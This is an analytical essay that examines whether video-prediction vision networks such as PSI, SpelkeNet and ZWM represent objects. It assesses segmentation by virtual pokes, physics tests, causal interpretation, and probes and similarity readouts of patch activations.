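The paper's text reports 28 of 40 HardParse pairs correct, or 70 percent, but its table reports 65 percent. On NYUv2, removing the smaller object first gets only about eight fewer pairs right than the full method. A correct removal order for a mug on a tray is therefore weak evidence that a system represents support. PSI's demonstrations would be more informative with scores on pairs where the smaller object supports the larger one, such as a cup with a big book balanced on it.

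### Hinges and cloth

For objects with moving parts, the direction of the poke determines what should move. Pushing a laptop's lid downwards should move only the lid, while pushing it sideways should move the whole laptop. Averaging over eight directions helps when the target is the whole object, but it can hide a part that moves separately.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested part segmentation on DragAMove. According to the *Survey on Modeling of Human-made Articulated Objects* (2024), this dataset contains synthetic pictures of an object in two states and the drags that move it from one to the other. The drags come from the known joints of 3D models. PSI reached an mIoU of 0.410, compared with 0.287 for the Flow Poke Transformer and 0.073 for Motion-I2V, which predicts a sequence of flow fields from a picture and a drag.

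PSI's lead is large, but 0.410 is a modest score. A segment that covers the whole part plus an extra area 1.4 times the part's size would get about the same IoU. If the lid and base of a laptop take up equal areas in the picture, a system that always returns the whole laptop scores 0.5 on the lid. The comparison includes no such baseline, so the average doesn't show how often PSI separated a part from the rest of its object. Venkatesh and colleagues report significance tests for other tasks but not for this one. Baumann and colleagues found that fine-tuning on synthetic data greatly improves their network's estimates of how articulated objects move, so the 0.287 may depend on which version the Stanford group tested.

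Some of the error may come from ambiguous drags. *DreamArt* (2025), a paper on making articulated 3D objects from single images, notes that a drag may not indicate which part should move or whether it should slide or turn. For example, a short drag to the right on a cabinet door could mean that the door slides, the door swings open or the whole cabinet moves.

Baumann and colleagues propose another way to find moving parts. They measure how much a poke changes the predicted distribution of motion at another point, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

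D = Σ P(m | poke) · ln [P(m | poke) / P(m)], over all motions m

Their network's distributions are continuous, so an integral replaces the sum. In a simplified case with only two outcomes, moving and staying still, if a poke on the lid raises another lid point's chance of moving from 40 to 90 percent, the divergence is 0.55. If the same poke lowers the base's chance of moving from 20 percent to zero, the divergence is 0.22, even though the base stays still. The measure responds to any change in the prediction, including greater certainty that something will not move, so the threshold has to exclude these cases.

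Cloth poses the opposite problem because it has no joints to divide it at. In one comparison, Venkatesh and colleagues show that PSI predicts motion across the whole of a rigid object but only near the poke on a deformable one. This is physically correct, but thresholding the predicted motion selects only a patch of the napkin, and poking elsewhere selects a different patch. A program could join overlapping patches until they cover the napkin, but the same rule would also join the mug to the tray unless the program first required that poking either part move the other.

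### Pushes that pass to another object

If the experimenter pushes a mug to the right, the mug may push a spoon ahead of it. Averaging over poke directions helps separate the spoon from the mug. Suppose only one of eight pokes moves the spoon, by 8 pixels for a poke of 10. The spoon's averaged dot product is 80/8 = 10. A mug that moves 8 pixels with its tray in every direction scores 80, so averaging doesn't separate it from the tray. Poking the spoon gives a less clear result, because a network may predict that the mug moves too, on the grounds that the mug could have pushed the spoon.

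The physics test that Aw and colleagues built for ZWM, in which a hand moves objects on a table, includes such pushes. It has 20 pairs of frames in each of five categories, or 100 in all:

- Cohesion: an object moves as a whole when the hand moves part of it.
- Support, top object: the main text describes this as motion of the top object, while the supplement describes an object falling when its support goes away.
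- Support, bottom object: the object on top moves along with the one below.
- Force transfer: the hand pushes one object into another.
- Force separation: an object stays still when the hand moves another one some distance away.

The main text's description of the second category could include lifting the mug while the tray stays, but the supplement's description excludes it. This difference matters for the asymmetry test.

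The annotators placed the 32-by-32-pixel patch that gives ZWM the hand's new position so that it wouldn't reveal where the object had gone. Each pair appears with eight random arrangements of revealed patches, which makes 800 evaluations per model. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the outcome than to the first frame. The billion-parameter ZWM trained on varied video is correct in essentially all cases, by both squared error and LPIPS. BabyZWM of the same size scores 95 and 99 percent on the two measures. V-JEPA2, which Aw and colleagues score on its predicted features, reaches 96 percent, but the version trained on the children's video gets only 37 percent.

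But the criterion is lenient. Suppose the hand's movement changes 4,000 pixels and the object's changes 1,500, all by the same amount. If a network moves the hand correctly but leaves the object where it was, its picture differs from the first frame in 4,000 pixels and from the outcome in only 1,500. It passes without predicting any interaction. A network could also pass by moving a large tray and leaving the mug floating in its old position.

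For this reason, Aw and colleagues also report a graded score. With d as a distance, it is:

graded = d(prediction, first frame) / [d(prediction, first frame) + d(prediction, outcome)]

A score of 0 means the network predicted no change, 1 means it matched the outcome, and anything above 0.5 would pass the original test. The table gives results for the billion-parameter BabyZWM, measured on the flow of the object that the hand moves. The last column is the share of examples with a flow error within 50 percent of its normalised scale.

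| Category | Graded score | Average flow error (pixels) | Within 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.93 | 6.9 | 98% |
| Support, top object | 0.79 | 22.6 | 84% |
| Support, bottom object | 0.74 | 21.3 | 83% |
| Force transfer | 0.89 | 14.4 | 93% |
| Force separation | 0.90 | 9.2 | 99% |

Predictions are clearly weaker in the support scenes than in the cohesion scenes. The error of 21 or 22 pixels is almost three patches wide, and the predictions in the sample pictures are blurrier. However, these scores cover the object that the hand manipulates. If the hand pulls the tray, the score of 0.74 mainly measures how well BabyZWM moved the tray, and is weak evidence of whether the mug came along.

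With both objects counted, the share within 50 percent stays at 83 percent when the bottom object moves, so the carried object doesn't appear to be harder to predict. For force transfer, the share falls from 93 to 86 percent, which suggests that the struck object is harder to predict. In the force-separation scenes, the average error for the distant object is only 1.1 pixels, which is good evidence that BabyZWM doesn't spread motion indiscriminately across the table.

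Aw and colleagues also ran a small test of mass. They moved one object into another without a hand, because a hand can push a light object hard enough to move a heavy one. The 12 scenes paired heavy objects, such as a brick, a dumbbell and a bag of rice, with light ones, such as a foam cube and a paper cup. BabyZWM predicted that a light object would stop against a heavy one and that a heavy object would push a light one along.

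They call this result preliminary. They ran each scene with a single random seed and computed no score. The prompt also fixes where the moved patch ends up, so when a light object stops just short of a brick, nothing in the prompt implies that the brick should move. One comparison avoids this problem by moving the same ball in the same way towards either a paper cup or a bag of rice. The network could still be responding to size or shape instead of mass, so comparing a large foam block with a small metal weight would be a better test.

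### Hidden parts, matching surfaces and shadows

None of these scenes shows whether a network moves an object as a unit or fills in motion across a uniform region. Three further tests would help distinguish these possibilities, but the PSI paper reports none of them, and ZWM's physics test doesn't include them.

One test would use partly hidden objects, as in the infant study with the rod behind a block. An experimenter could photograph a pencil lying behind a mug, poke the left end and measure whether the model predicts that the right end moves too. If the model only fills in a continuous region, the predicted motion would stop at the mug. Control photographs should show the ends of two different pencils, in line in some pictures and at an angle in others. Aw and colleagues left object permanence out of their test because it requires memory over several frames, but this version needs only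 one photograph because both ends stay in view.

Another test scene would have two objects with the same texture in contact, such as two white plates side by side. If the network relies on uniform texture to identify objects, it should predict that poking one plate also moves the other. A mug with a red body and a white handle would test for the opposite error, because a network that relies on colour would predict that poking the body leaves the handle still.

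Shadows need a different control. When the mug moves, its shadow moves too, so a network that predicts the picture correctly will move both. Poking from both sides doesn't separate them, because under a fixed lamp the shadow moves if and only if the mug does, just as the handle moves with the body. The experimenter could instead check the table's grain in the predicted picture, which should stay in place as the dark area shifts over it. A network that treats the shadow as part of the mug would move the grain too.

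## What a segment obtained this way does and does not imply

The argument from segments to objects is an inference to the best explanation. The network was trained without labeled object boundaries. Yet when one small patch of a mug is made to move, the network predicts that the whole mug will move, and moving the patch in other directions produces much the same region. This agreement would be very unlikely if the network had no information about objects.

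A ZWM picture has 1,024 patches, and each could move with the poke or stay still, so the number of possible segments has roughly 300 digits. Aw and colleagues trained a billion-parameter ZWM on the Big Video Dataset, about 7,000 hours of video from the internet and research collections. Its segments have an mIoU of 0.610 on SpelkeBench. SAM2 scores 0.622 at the same resolution, and a system that always returned the whole picture would score 0.096.

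Aw and colleagues also measured how well a BabyZWM network could predict a frame from a few of its patches. They gave it the first frame of each of 100 clips and a growing share of the second frame, and scored it only on patches that they never revealed. Revealing ten patches removed 65 percent of the error, and revealing 102 removed about 90 percent. The network must have learned a good deal about which parts of a picture move together. Some of this improvement doesn't require knowledge of objects, though, because a single patch of background can reveal how the camera panned.

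### Different networks with the same segments

A poke tests which output a network gives for which input. Two networks can agree on every input and still work differently inside. Let x₁ and x₂ be the motions that an experimenter imposes on the body and handle of a mug, and y₁ and y₂ the predicted motions of the two parts. Here are two tiny networks:

Network A: h = x₁ + x₂, then y₁ = h and y₂ = h

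Network B: h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, then y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ + h₂

If the experimenter pokes the mug's body by 10 pixels, both networks move the body and the handle by 10 pixels. Their outputs match for every other poke too, so pokes alone can't distinguish them. But A has one internal unit, h, for the whole mug, while B has a unit for each part, with h₁ for the body, and connections between them. This difference shows only when someone changes the units. Switching off h stops the mug wherever the poke lands, whereas switching off h₁ stops it only when the poke lands on the body.

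One reply is that B's solution is wasteful. For an object of 16 patches, A needs 32 connections and B needs 16 × 32 = 512 if we count its input connections in the same dense form, or 272 if we count only those it uses. A network with limited capacity that has to handle new photographs should therefore tend towards shared units. This reply is weaker for transformers than for the toy networks, because a transformer's attention mechanism already compares patches pair by pair, so pairwise grouping needs little extra capacity.

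The network was not trained on the test photographs, so it can't have memorised its predictions for them. It must compute from each photograph what would move with what, which requires information about grouping somewhere in the computation. But that information may exist only as part of the prediction for a particular poke. The final layers have to contain the predicted flow, and that flow already outlines the mug.

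A segment obtained by poking does not show whether the network grouped the parts before the poke or only in response to it, because the segment would be the same either way. In SpelkeNet and PSI, this question can be made fairly precise. Both process a sequence in order, with the image tokens before the poke, so the activations at the image tokens are the same wherever the poke lands. If those activations already group the handle with the body, the network has a description of the scene that does not depend on the poke. If the grouping appears only after the poke, the network computes it again each time.

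### Predicting orbits without forces

Kepler's laws predict a planet's position at any time from the shape, orientation and timing of its ellipse, without describing the force that causes the motion. Newton's law of gravitation gives the same ellipse for a single planet orbiting the sun, but it also predicts how the orbit changes when another massive body passes nearby. Someone who checked a forecaster's predictions only for the undisturbed orbit could not tell which of the two the forecaster was using.

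*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a way to look for the difference in trained networks. The paper uses "world model" for a postulated structure behind the data, such as Newtonian mechanics, and "foundation model" for the trained network. The two operate in different spaces, which makes it hard to define what it would mean for the network to have recovered the structure. The paper's solution is an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency towards some functions rather than others when the data leave the choice open. The probe works as follows:

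1. Postulate a world model.
2. Generate many small synthetic datasets that are consistent with it.
3. Fit the trained network to each dataset separately.
4. Compare how the fitted networks extrapolate with the functions that the world model allows.

A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics from orbits should learn Newtonian functions easily. Accurate orbit forecasts do not guarantee this, since a network that had learned only Kepler's ellipses would forecast the orbits just as well.

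An experimenter could adapt the probe to objects by assigning an arbitrary number to each object in a picture, say 3 to the mug and 7 to the tray, and fitting the network to the numbers at a few patches. If the labelled patches lie on the mug's red body, a network biased towards objects should extend the 3 to the mug's white handle, while one biased towards colour should give the handle some other value. Repeating this with new numbers and pictures would show whether the network generally extends the numbers by object or by colour. The numbers have nothing to do with motion, so extending them by object would suggest that the grouping is available for more than the task it was learned for.

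This test would still provide evidence only from inputs and outputs, and fitting changes the network. A network might learn object labels quickly from features it never used to predict motion. It might also predict motion using a representation of objects that the fitting procedure can't easily exploit. A failure would therefore cast doubt on the claim that the network has a general notion of objects, but it would not refute the narrower claim that the network uses such a notion to predict motion.

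### Following edges and textures

A network could also find most objects without any notion of an object, by extending the imposed motion until it meets a strong edge, or by spreading it over similar texture. Many everyday things have a fairly uniform surface and a clear outline, so both rules would often return the right segment. Touching plates and a two-coloured mug can expose such rules, and the table sets out what each rule predicts for a mug with bold red and white stripes and for two plain white mugs that touch:

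| What guides the predicted motion | Poke a red stripe on the striped mug | Pull one of two touching white mugs away from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest strong edge | Only that stripe moves | One mug moves if there is a clear line between them, otherwise both |
| Similar texture | Red stripes move, white ones stay | Both mugs move |
| Familiar shape | The whole mug moves | One mug moves |
| What is physically joined | The whole mug moves | One mug moves |

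The direction of the push matters in the last column, because pushing one mug into the other should move both. Neither scene distinguishes the last two rows. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs an unfamiliar combination, such as a cup visibly taped to a book. A network that has only learned the shapes of cups would predict that the cup moves without the book.

A good average on SpelkeBench can't settle this. A rule with an IoU of 0.8 on the four fifths of objects with plain surfaces and 0.2 on the rest would have an mIoU of 0.68, about the same as SpelkeNet's. Venkatesh and colleagues' examples are more informative. Where SAM2 stops at a printed design, SpelkeNet tends to return the whole object, which is evidence against the nearest-edge rule. They also report that methods based on DINO features merge objects of the same category. But these are selected pictures, and the benchmark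 has no separate scores for striped objects or neighbouring objects that look alike.

Responses that depend on physics are harder to explain by simple filling-in. Motion from a poke at the bottom of a stack crosses clear edges, while motion on cloth fades before the material ends. If the model only spread motion up to the nearest edge, the motion should stop at the edge of the bottom object and cover the whole cloth. A more complex rule based on appearance could still produce these results, for instance by treating folds as a sign that motion won't spread.

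A network can use edges or texture and still find objects. These cues are often the only evidence in a still photograph, and the adults in Kellman and Spelke's study also judged the motionless rod to be connected. But the network must be able to override them when other evidence conflicts, and the striped mug and the taped cup test whether it can.

### Observing a motion and causing one

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing an event from making it happen. Intervening on a mug's motion, in his sense, means setting that motion from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes, and letting everything else in the scene run as before. In his notation, this is do(mug moves).

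Imagine 100 training clips in which a mug moves. In 80 of them, someone lifts the mug off a tray. In the other 20, someone carries the tray with the mug on it. Friction aside, the two probabilities for a scene in which nobody is carrying the tray are:

P(tray moves | mug moves) = 20/100 = 0.2

P(tray moves | do(mug moves)) = 0

A network that gives the tray a 0.2 chance of moving has learned the clips correctly, but pushing only the mug would leave the tray still. The 0.2 comes from a common cause, the carrying, which moves both the mug and the tray.

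A virtual poke gives the first probability, because SpelkeNet and PSI receive the poke as if it were an observed motion. Aw and colleagues call their version approximate causal inference and compare the predictor to a learned equation for the world's dynamics. That description is accurate for the network, because the experimenter intervenes on its input and so causes the prediction to change. But this does not show that the mug's motion would cause the tray to move.

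The segment can therefore depend on who filmed the training videos. Take the picture used earlier, with 1,000 pixels of mug, 3,000 of tray and 6,000 of wall, and a poke of 10 pixels that the mug follows completely. The mug's dot product is 100. If the tray moves in 20 clips out of 100, its average is 20, and Otsu's method selects the mug alone. In footage from a café where waiters carry the tray in 80 clips out of 100, the tray's average would be 80, and it would join the segment, even though the mug, the tray and the physics are the same in both collections. The tray starts to be included when it moves in about 38 clips out of 100.

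PSI's internet videos were also selected for human action and motion. Venkatesh and colleagues collected them with search queries that a language model generated from categories of human action, with additional sports, physical activities and product reviews. They then dropped videos with too little motion. When a reviewer picks up a product and turns it around, the clip shows the object moving separately from its support. Such choices could have a large effect. The billion-parameter ZWM scores 0.500 when trained on children's video and 0.610 when trained on the Big Video Dataset, although the latter is also much larger and more varied.

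A missing hand can make matters worse. Bear and colleagues note that inanimate objects usually move only when something, such as a hand, moves them. Suppose a hand is visible in all 80 lifting clips but out of frame in 5 of the 20 carrying clips. Those 5 clips are the closest matches for a photograph with no hand in it, and the tray moves in every one. Training would therefore push the network's estimate for such a photograph from 0.2 towards 1, though a network that generalises well need not go all the way.

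Camera conditioning removes one common cause of motion. If the collection also contains 100 clips in which only the camera turns, the images of the mug and tray move together in those clips too. The probability that the tray moves, given that the mug moves, rises to (20 + 100)/200 = 0.6. Telling the network that the camera is stationary brings the probability back to 0.2. The remaining 0.2 comes from clips in which the tray is carried, which camera conditioning doesn't address.

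Varied pokes help when the common cause favours certain directions. Suppose 70 of the 80 lifts go up and 10 go sideways, while 2 of the 20 carried trays go up and 18 go sideways. The tray's probability of moving is then 2/72, or 0.03, for an upward poke and 18/28, or 0.64, for a sideways one. With a sideways poke alone, the segment would include the tray. Averaging the two directions gives 0.34, which is just low enough to exclude it. Repeating the sideways poke with new random samples would only make the estimate of 0.64 more precise.

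The segmentation procedures do not specify what causes the motion. An experimenter can get closer to an intervention by specifying that cause in the network's input, as Aw and colleagues do in their physics test by showing where the hand ends up. If nothing that makes people push mugs also moves trays in some other way, then the probability that the tray moves when a hand pushes the mug is the same whether the experimenter observes the push or causes it.

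Supporters of the method can reply that the conditional probability is the right quantity. Bear and colleagues define a Spelke object as physical stuff that "moves together during commonplace physical interactions", and observation can show how often things move together in ordinary life. On that definition, a tray and mug that nearly always travel together come close to being one object. Chen and colleagues' formal definition refers to "any sequence of actions", so applying it requires knowing what an intervention would show. The two definitions agree that the body and handle of a mug belong to one object. They differ on things that could move separately but seldom do, where a segment is evidence about how things are usually moved as well as about which things are objects.

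### What the procedure contributes

A segment obtained without object labels can still depend on other kinds of labels. SpelkeNet's flow tokens, like PSI's, came from SEA-RAFT, a supervised flow network, so they depend indirectly on labelled motion. CWM's training needed no flow, but its SpelkeBench segments relied on RAFT, an earlier supervised flow network. ZWM needs no outside flow network for training or for extracting segments.

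| Network | Flow network in training | Flow network for extracting segments | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | None | RAFT | 0.481 |
| SpelkeNet | SEA-RAFT | None | 0.681 |
| PSI | SEA-RAFT | None | 0.681 |
| ZWM (one billion parameters, Big Video Dataset) | None | None | 0.610 |

When the camera is still and a single mug moves, the flow map is the mug's silhouette, which is nearly a segmentation label. Bear and colleagues say such clips can provide a strong signal for learning to segment objects at rest. They also note that flow networks do poorly on surfaces with little contrast, and that their designers compensate with regularisation, which favours smooth solutions. So if the mug is plain, the flow network may have filled in some of its uniform motion in the training data, and SpelkeNet and PSI would learn to copy it.

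SEA-RAFT needs two frames and estimates motion that has already happened, whereas SpelkeNet has to predict from one photograph what a poke would move. PSI also acquired much of its ability without flow. The paper's supplement describes 500,000 training steps on appearance and camera tokens alone, followed by 200,000 with flow tokens added. PSI-RGB, the variant without flow tokens, reached 0.576 when flow was measured in generated pictures.

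ZWM is the better evidence here because it learned from the same video collection as PSI and reached 0.610 without any labelled motion. The one-billion-parameter PSI scored 0.672. Labelled flow may account for some of the 0.06 difference, but PSI also works at twice the resolution and predicts probabilities instead of a single average, and either of these could matter as much.

ZWM still depends on human choices. Aw and colleagues chose the size and direction of the shifts, the fixed corners and the threshold. The rule that regions moving together form one object matters more than any of these settings, and it is in the program that processes the network's predictions. The network itself outputs only a picture in which some pixels have moved, and nothing in that picture marks the mug as an object.

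Aw and colleagues accept much of this. They describe such programs as instructions and argue that every method of getting an answer from a network needs some. They suggest that in infants the programs belong to a small innate scaffold, perhaps circuits hard-wired by evolution, while knowledge of how scenes behave comes from experience. If so, the predictor and the program find objects together. This is a coherent hypothesis about infants, but accepting it means giving up the stronger claim that the predictor has a notion of objects on its own.

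The program can't produce good segments from every network, though. Aw and colleagues applied it to networks that had the same design and were trained on the same children's video, but with different masking. The standard version, with 170 million parameters, scored 0.496. A version trained with 45 percent of both frames hidden scored 0.213, and one with 90 percent of both hidden scored 0.479. The first two scores show that the result depends heavily on what the network has learned. The third suggests that hiding much of the second frame matters more for segmentation than showing all of the first.

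### Room for error

Most philosophers would not accept a reliable link between activations and objects as enough to show that a network represents objects, because a representation can be wrong. Smoke is reliably linked to fire, but it can't misrepresent fire. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed influential accounts of this difference based on function. On their accounts, a state represents what it is supposed to indicate or correspond to, and misrepresents when it fails to do so. Many accounts also require the rest of the system to use the state as a stand-in for the object.

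Errors in segments obtained by poking a network are hard to interpret. If the network predicts that a spoon will move with a mug, it may have wrongly treated the two as one object, correctly predicted that the mug will push the spoon, or blurred together two possible futures. Training penalizes the network for wrong predictions of motion but provides no separate standard for what counts as an object.

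If a network misrepresents an object, its errors should at least be consistent. Suppose a tray has a realistic, life-size mug printed on it. A network that takes the print for a real mug should predict that it will slide off when poked, wherever and in whichever direction the experimenter pokes it. When the experimenter pokes the tray and holds the printed mug still with a stop-motion patch, the network should predict that the whole print stays behind. If the print moves as a unit in some predictions and smears along with the tray in others, there is less reason to say that the network has mistaken it for a mug. Consistent errors would be good evidence that many predictions depend on one grouping, but finding where the network represents that grouping requires examining its activations.

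## Reading object membership from activations

A vision transformer represents each patch of a photograph as a vector, which it updates at each layer. Each vector is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller ZWM and 1,280 in the larger. If the network has grouped the body and handle of a mug before anyone intervenes on the motion of either part, researchers may be able to detect the grouping by comparing the vectors of different patches directly or by training a classifier on pairs of them.

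### Comparing one patch with the rest

Aw and colleagues used similarity to segment the SpelkeBench photographs with ZWM and several other networks. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the photograph and take the patch vectors from one layer.
2. Choose a seed patch on the annotated object.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the seed's vector and every other patch's vector.
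4. Keep the patches whose similarity exceeds a threshold τ.
5. Discard kept patches that don't connect to the seed through other kept patches, and scale the remaining region up to the size of the photograph.

With h_s for the seed's vector and h_j for that of patch j, the similarity is:

cos(h_s, h_j) = (h_s · h_j) / (|h_s| |h_j|)

The fifth step limits what the method can find. If a pencil lies behind a mug, this step drops the far end of the pencil even if its vectors exactly match those of the near end.

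Cosine similarity also depends on everything the vectors contain. Suppose each vector has three numbers, one for red, one for white and one for object membership, which is 1 on a mug and −1 on a spoon. The mug has a red body and a white handle, and the spoon is red:

| Patch | Vector | Similarity to the mug's body |
|---|---|---|
| Body of the mug | (4, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Handle of the mug | (0, 4, 1) | 0.06 |
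| Spoon | (4, 0, −1) | 0.88 |

Any threshold that includes the handle also includes the spoon, even though the third number separates the two objects perfectly. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for single variables, between those that span the main directions in which a network's activations vary and those that are easy to decode but account for little of the variance. In the example, membership makes up only a seventeenth of each vector's squared length.

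The readout can also succeed for the wrong reason. For example, colour alone is enough to perfectly segment a plain red mug on a white table.

### Two readouts of the same network

Aw and colleagues compared this feature readout with their usual perturbation readout. The scores are mIoU on SpelkeBench. BVD is the Big Video Dataset, and ResNet-50 is an older network trained on labelled photographs.

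| Network | Input size (pixels) | Feature readout | Perturbation readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZWM, 170 million parameters, BVD | 256 | 0.383 | 0.522 |
| ZWM, one billion parameters, BVD | 256 | 0.385 | 0.610 |
| BabyZWM, 170 million parameters | 256 | 0.417 | 0.496 |
| BabyZWM, one billion parameters | 256 | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| DINOv3 (Large) | 256 | 0.484 | – |
| DINOv3 (Large) | 512 | 0.568 | – |
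| V-JEPA2 (Large) | 256 | 0.252 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 256 | 0.396 | – |

The two readouts rank the ZWM networks differently. Two changes that raise the perturbation score have little effect on the feature score, which uses cosine similarity. Enlarging the BVD network raises its perturbation score by 0.088 and its feature score by only 0.002. For the billion-parameter network, replacing the children's video with BVD raises the perturbation score by 0.110 but lowers the feature score by 0.029.

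DINOv3 learned from still images, yet at 512 pixels its features outscore the perturbation readout of every ZWM network except the largest one trained on BVD. A network therefore doesn't need to predict motion to group patches in a way that often matches movable objects. The comparison is complicated because DINOv3's patches are twice as wide as ZWM's. When both networks receive the same 256-pixel image, DINOv3 divides it into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and ZWM into a 32-by-32 grid. DINOv3 also has a 32-by-32 grid at 512 pixels, but it then receives four times as many pixels as ZWM. Since DINOv3 scores 0.568 on that grid, the grid size can't be the main reason ZWM's features score only 0.385.

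For each network, Aw and colleagues tried nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, at a range of layers and reported the best combination. This favours the feature readout, because they chose the combination by its score on SpelkeBench itself. But a finer search above 0.9 might raise the scores of V-JEPA2 and DINOv3. In several layers of V-JEPA2, nearly every threshold returns the whole photograph, because all the vectors point in almost the same direction. In one late layer of DINOv3, the score jumps from 0.149 at a threshold of 0.8 to 0.547 at 0.9. ZWM's best threshold lies in the middle of the range, so its low score is not caused by the search stopping at 0.9.

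The feature score of the billion-parameter BVD network is highest in the middle layers. It is 0.188 in the first layer, 0.385 in layers 16 and 24, and 0.200 in the last. Aw and colleagues suggest that ZWM's last layers specialise in producing pixels, though they are discussing how well the layers predict brain activity. This specialisation would also explain why similarity between vectors in those layers is a poor guide to object membership.

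The scores in the table fit two plausible explanations for the gap between 0.385 and 0.610. ZWM may store object membership in a form that cosine similarity misses, as with the third number in the example. Or it may store only local cues, such as continuous edges and matching surfaces, and combine them into an object once a displaced patch makes it predict motion. Some gap might appear even if ZWM stored object membership perfectly, because the perturbation readout draws its boundaries pixel by pixel and combines eight directions of motion.

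### Changing the training as well as the readout

Aw and colleagues also tested whether ZWM's training or its readout accounts for its performance. They applied both readouts to the standard 170-million-parameter BabyZWM and to the two symmetric versions, which were trained with the same share of each frame hidden.

The feature readout estimates optical flow by matching a patch in one frame to the patch with the most similar vector in the other frame. It estimates depth the same way, using the two images of a stereo pair. Flow scores are the share of points placed within a given distance of the correct position, averaged over five distances from 1 to 16 pixels. Depth scores are the percentage of point pairs ranked correctly, with 50 percent expected by chance.

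| Training and readout | Flow | Depth (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, features | 0.526 | 87.2 | 0.417 |
| Standard, perturbation | 0.616 | 94.2 | 0.496 |
| 90% of both frames hidden, features | 0.344 | 69.5 | 0.379 |
| 90% of both frames hidden, perturbation | 0.542 | 71.8 | 0.479 |
| 45% of both frames hidden, features | 0.127 | 54.3 | 0.163 |
| 45% of both frames hidden, perturbation | 0.482 | 73.8 | 0.213 |

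Standard training with the perturbation readout gives the best result on every task, but the readout matters more for segmentation and the training matters more for depth. Using features instead of perturbation worsens the segmentation result by 0.079, while hiding 90 percent of both frames in training worsens it by only 0.017. For depth, the same two changes worsen the result by 7 and 22 points, respectively. Depth depends on matching surfaces between two pictures, and Aw and colleagues argue that predicting a mostly hidden frame from a complete one forces the network to learn such matches.

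The depth comparison between readouts is approximate because they used different sets of stereo pairs. The feature readout used 164 pairs, some of them upside down, while the perturbation scores of 94.2 and 71.8 percent correspond to 97 and 74 of the 103 upright pairs. Comparisons between training methods under the same readout aren't affected.

In their main text, Aw and colleagues write that symmetric training produces features "similar in nearest-neighbor geometry" to the standard ones but drastically worse perturbation results. Neither symmetric version fits this description well. They say that the symmetric network received the same total amount of information as the standard one. This matches the version with 45 percent hidden, which sees 55 percent of each of two frames, because the standard network sees one whole frame and a tenth of another, and both add up to 110 percent of a frame.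 However, that version's features are much worse than the standard ones on all three tasks. The version with 90 percent hidden has fairly similar features for segmentation, but its perturbation score on that task is almost as good as the standard network's. Its depth score does fit "drastically worse". In the supplement, they conclude instead that both symmetric versions have worse representations, which the table supports better.

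### How segmentation develops during training

BabyZWM's segmentation by perturbation improves late and unevenly. The network makes half of its eventual gain in the first 13 percent of training but takes 70 percent to make four fifths of it. The 70 percent figure is a lower bound, because the score was still rising when training ended.

Aw and colleagues measure this gain relative to the untrained network's score but don't report that score, which would be a useful baseline for both readouts. An untrained network's vectors still depend on the colours of the patches, so cosine similarity could pick out a red mug on a white table before any learning. The first layers of the trained ZWM networks have done little processing, yet they score between 0.188 and 0.295 by feature readout, compared with 0.096 for always returning the whole photograph.

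The perturbation readout depends on predicting a plausible movement and then measuring it with tracers, so its late improvement may reflect better motion prediction rather than a better representation of objects. Applying the feature readout to the same training checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations. If the feature score levelled off early while the perturbation score kept rising, the later gains would come from something other than the grouping that cosine similarity detects.

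### Training a probe to recognise the same object

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. Unlike cosine similarity, it can learn which parts of the vectors matter. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to predict a relation they call IsSameObject, which holds when two patches belong to the same object. Their main probe is quadratic:

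P(same) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here x and y are the two patch vectors, W is a learned table of weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps the result to a value from 0 to 1. In the mug example, W could give colour zero weight and multiply only the third numbers. The body and handle would then give 1 × 1 = 1, and the body and spoon would give 1 × (−1) = −1.

Li and colleagues also tried a linear probe, which weights each vector separately and adds the results. It did much worse, and they conclude that the relation has a quadratic form in the network. But a linear probe would fail even on the ideal code in the example, so the poor result reflects the limits of the probe as much as it reflects the network. Two patches on the mug add up to 2, two on the spoon to −2, and one on each to 0, so no single cut-off separates the same-object pairs from the mixed pair.

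They used photographs from ADE20K, divided each into 1,369 patches, and sampled 64 of them per training pass. The table gives the accuracy of the quadratic probe at each network's best layer. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and MAE is a masked autoencoder.

| Network or baseline | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 |
| Transformer trained on labelled photographs | 84.2 |
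| CLIP | 82.9 |
| Threshold on patch distance | 77.2 |
| MAE | 76.3 |
| Always answering "different" | 72.6 |

Nearly three quarters of the pairs come from different objects, so 90.2 percent accuracy is less impressive than it looks, though it is still almost two thirds fewer errors than always answering "different objects" would give. Li and colleagues say the distance in the fifth row is between patch embeddings, but they also say this baseline captures dataset statistics, which suggests distance in the image. If so, the distance between two patches in the image predicts whether they belong to the same object slightly better than MAE's vectors do.

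They report that the probe also beats cosine similarity. As printed, the formula for that baseline has a minus sign in front of the similarity, and its only trained part is a constant, so greater similarity would make the baseline less likely to answer "same". Unless the minus sign is a misprint, the baseline could hardly have succeeded.

### Checking what the probe has learned by itself

DINOv2-Large represents each patch as a vector of 1,024 numbers, so W has about a million entries. With so many weights, a probe might learn a rule for recognising objects that the network never computed. A control task tests for this by training the probe on arbitrary labels that the network is unlikely to encode. An experimenter could sort patches into many types by appearance, give each type a random label, and train the probe to predict whether two patches' labels match. If the probe scores 90 percent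 on real objects and 60 percent on the arbitrary labels, most of its success depends on what the network encodes. If it scores 88 percent on the arbitrary labels, the 90 percent is weak evidence that the network encodes objects.

Li and colleagues compare networks instead. The same kind of probe, trained on the same labels, beats the constant answer by 17.6 points with DINOv2-Large but by only 3.7 with MAE. The probe can't have produced the answer alone, or it would have done as well with MAE. But DINOv2 might still supply good cues, such as object categories, that the probe then combines into an answer about objects.

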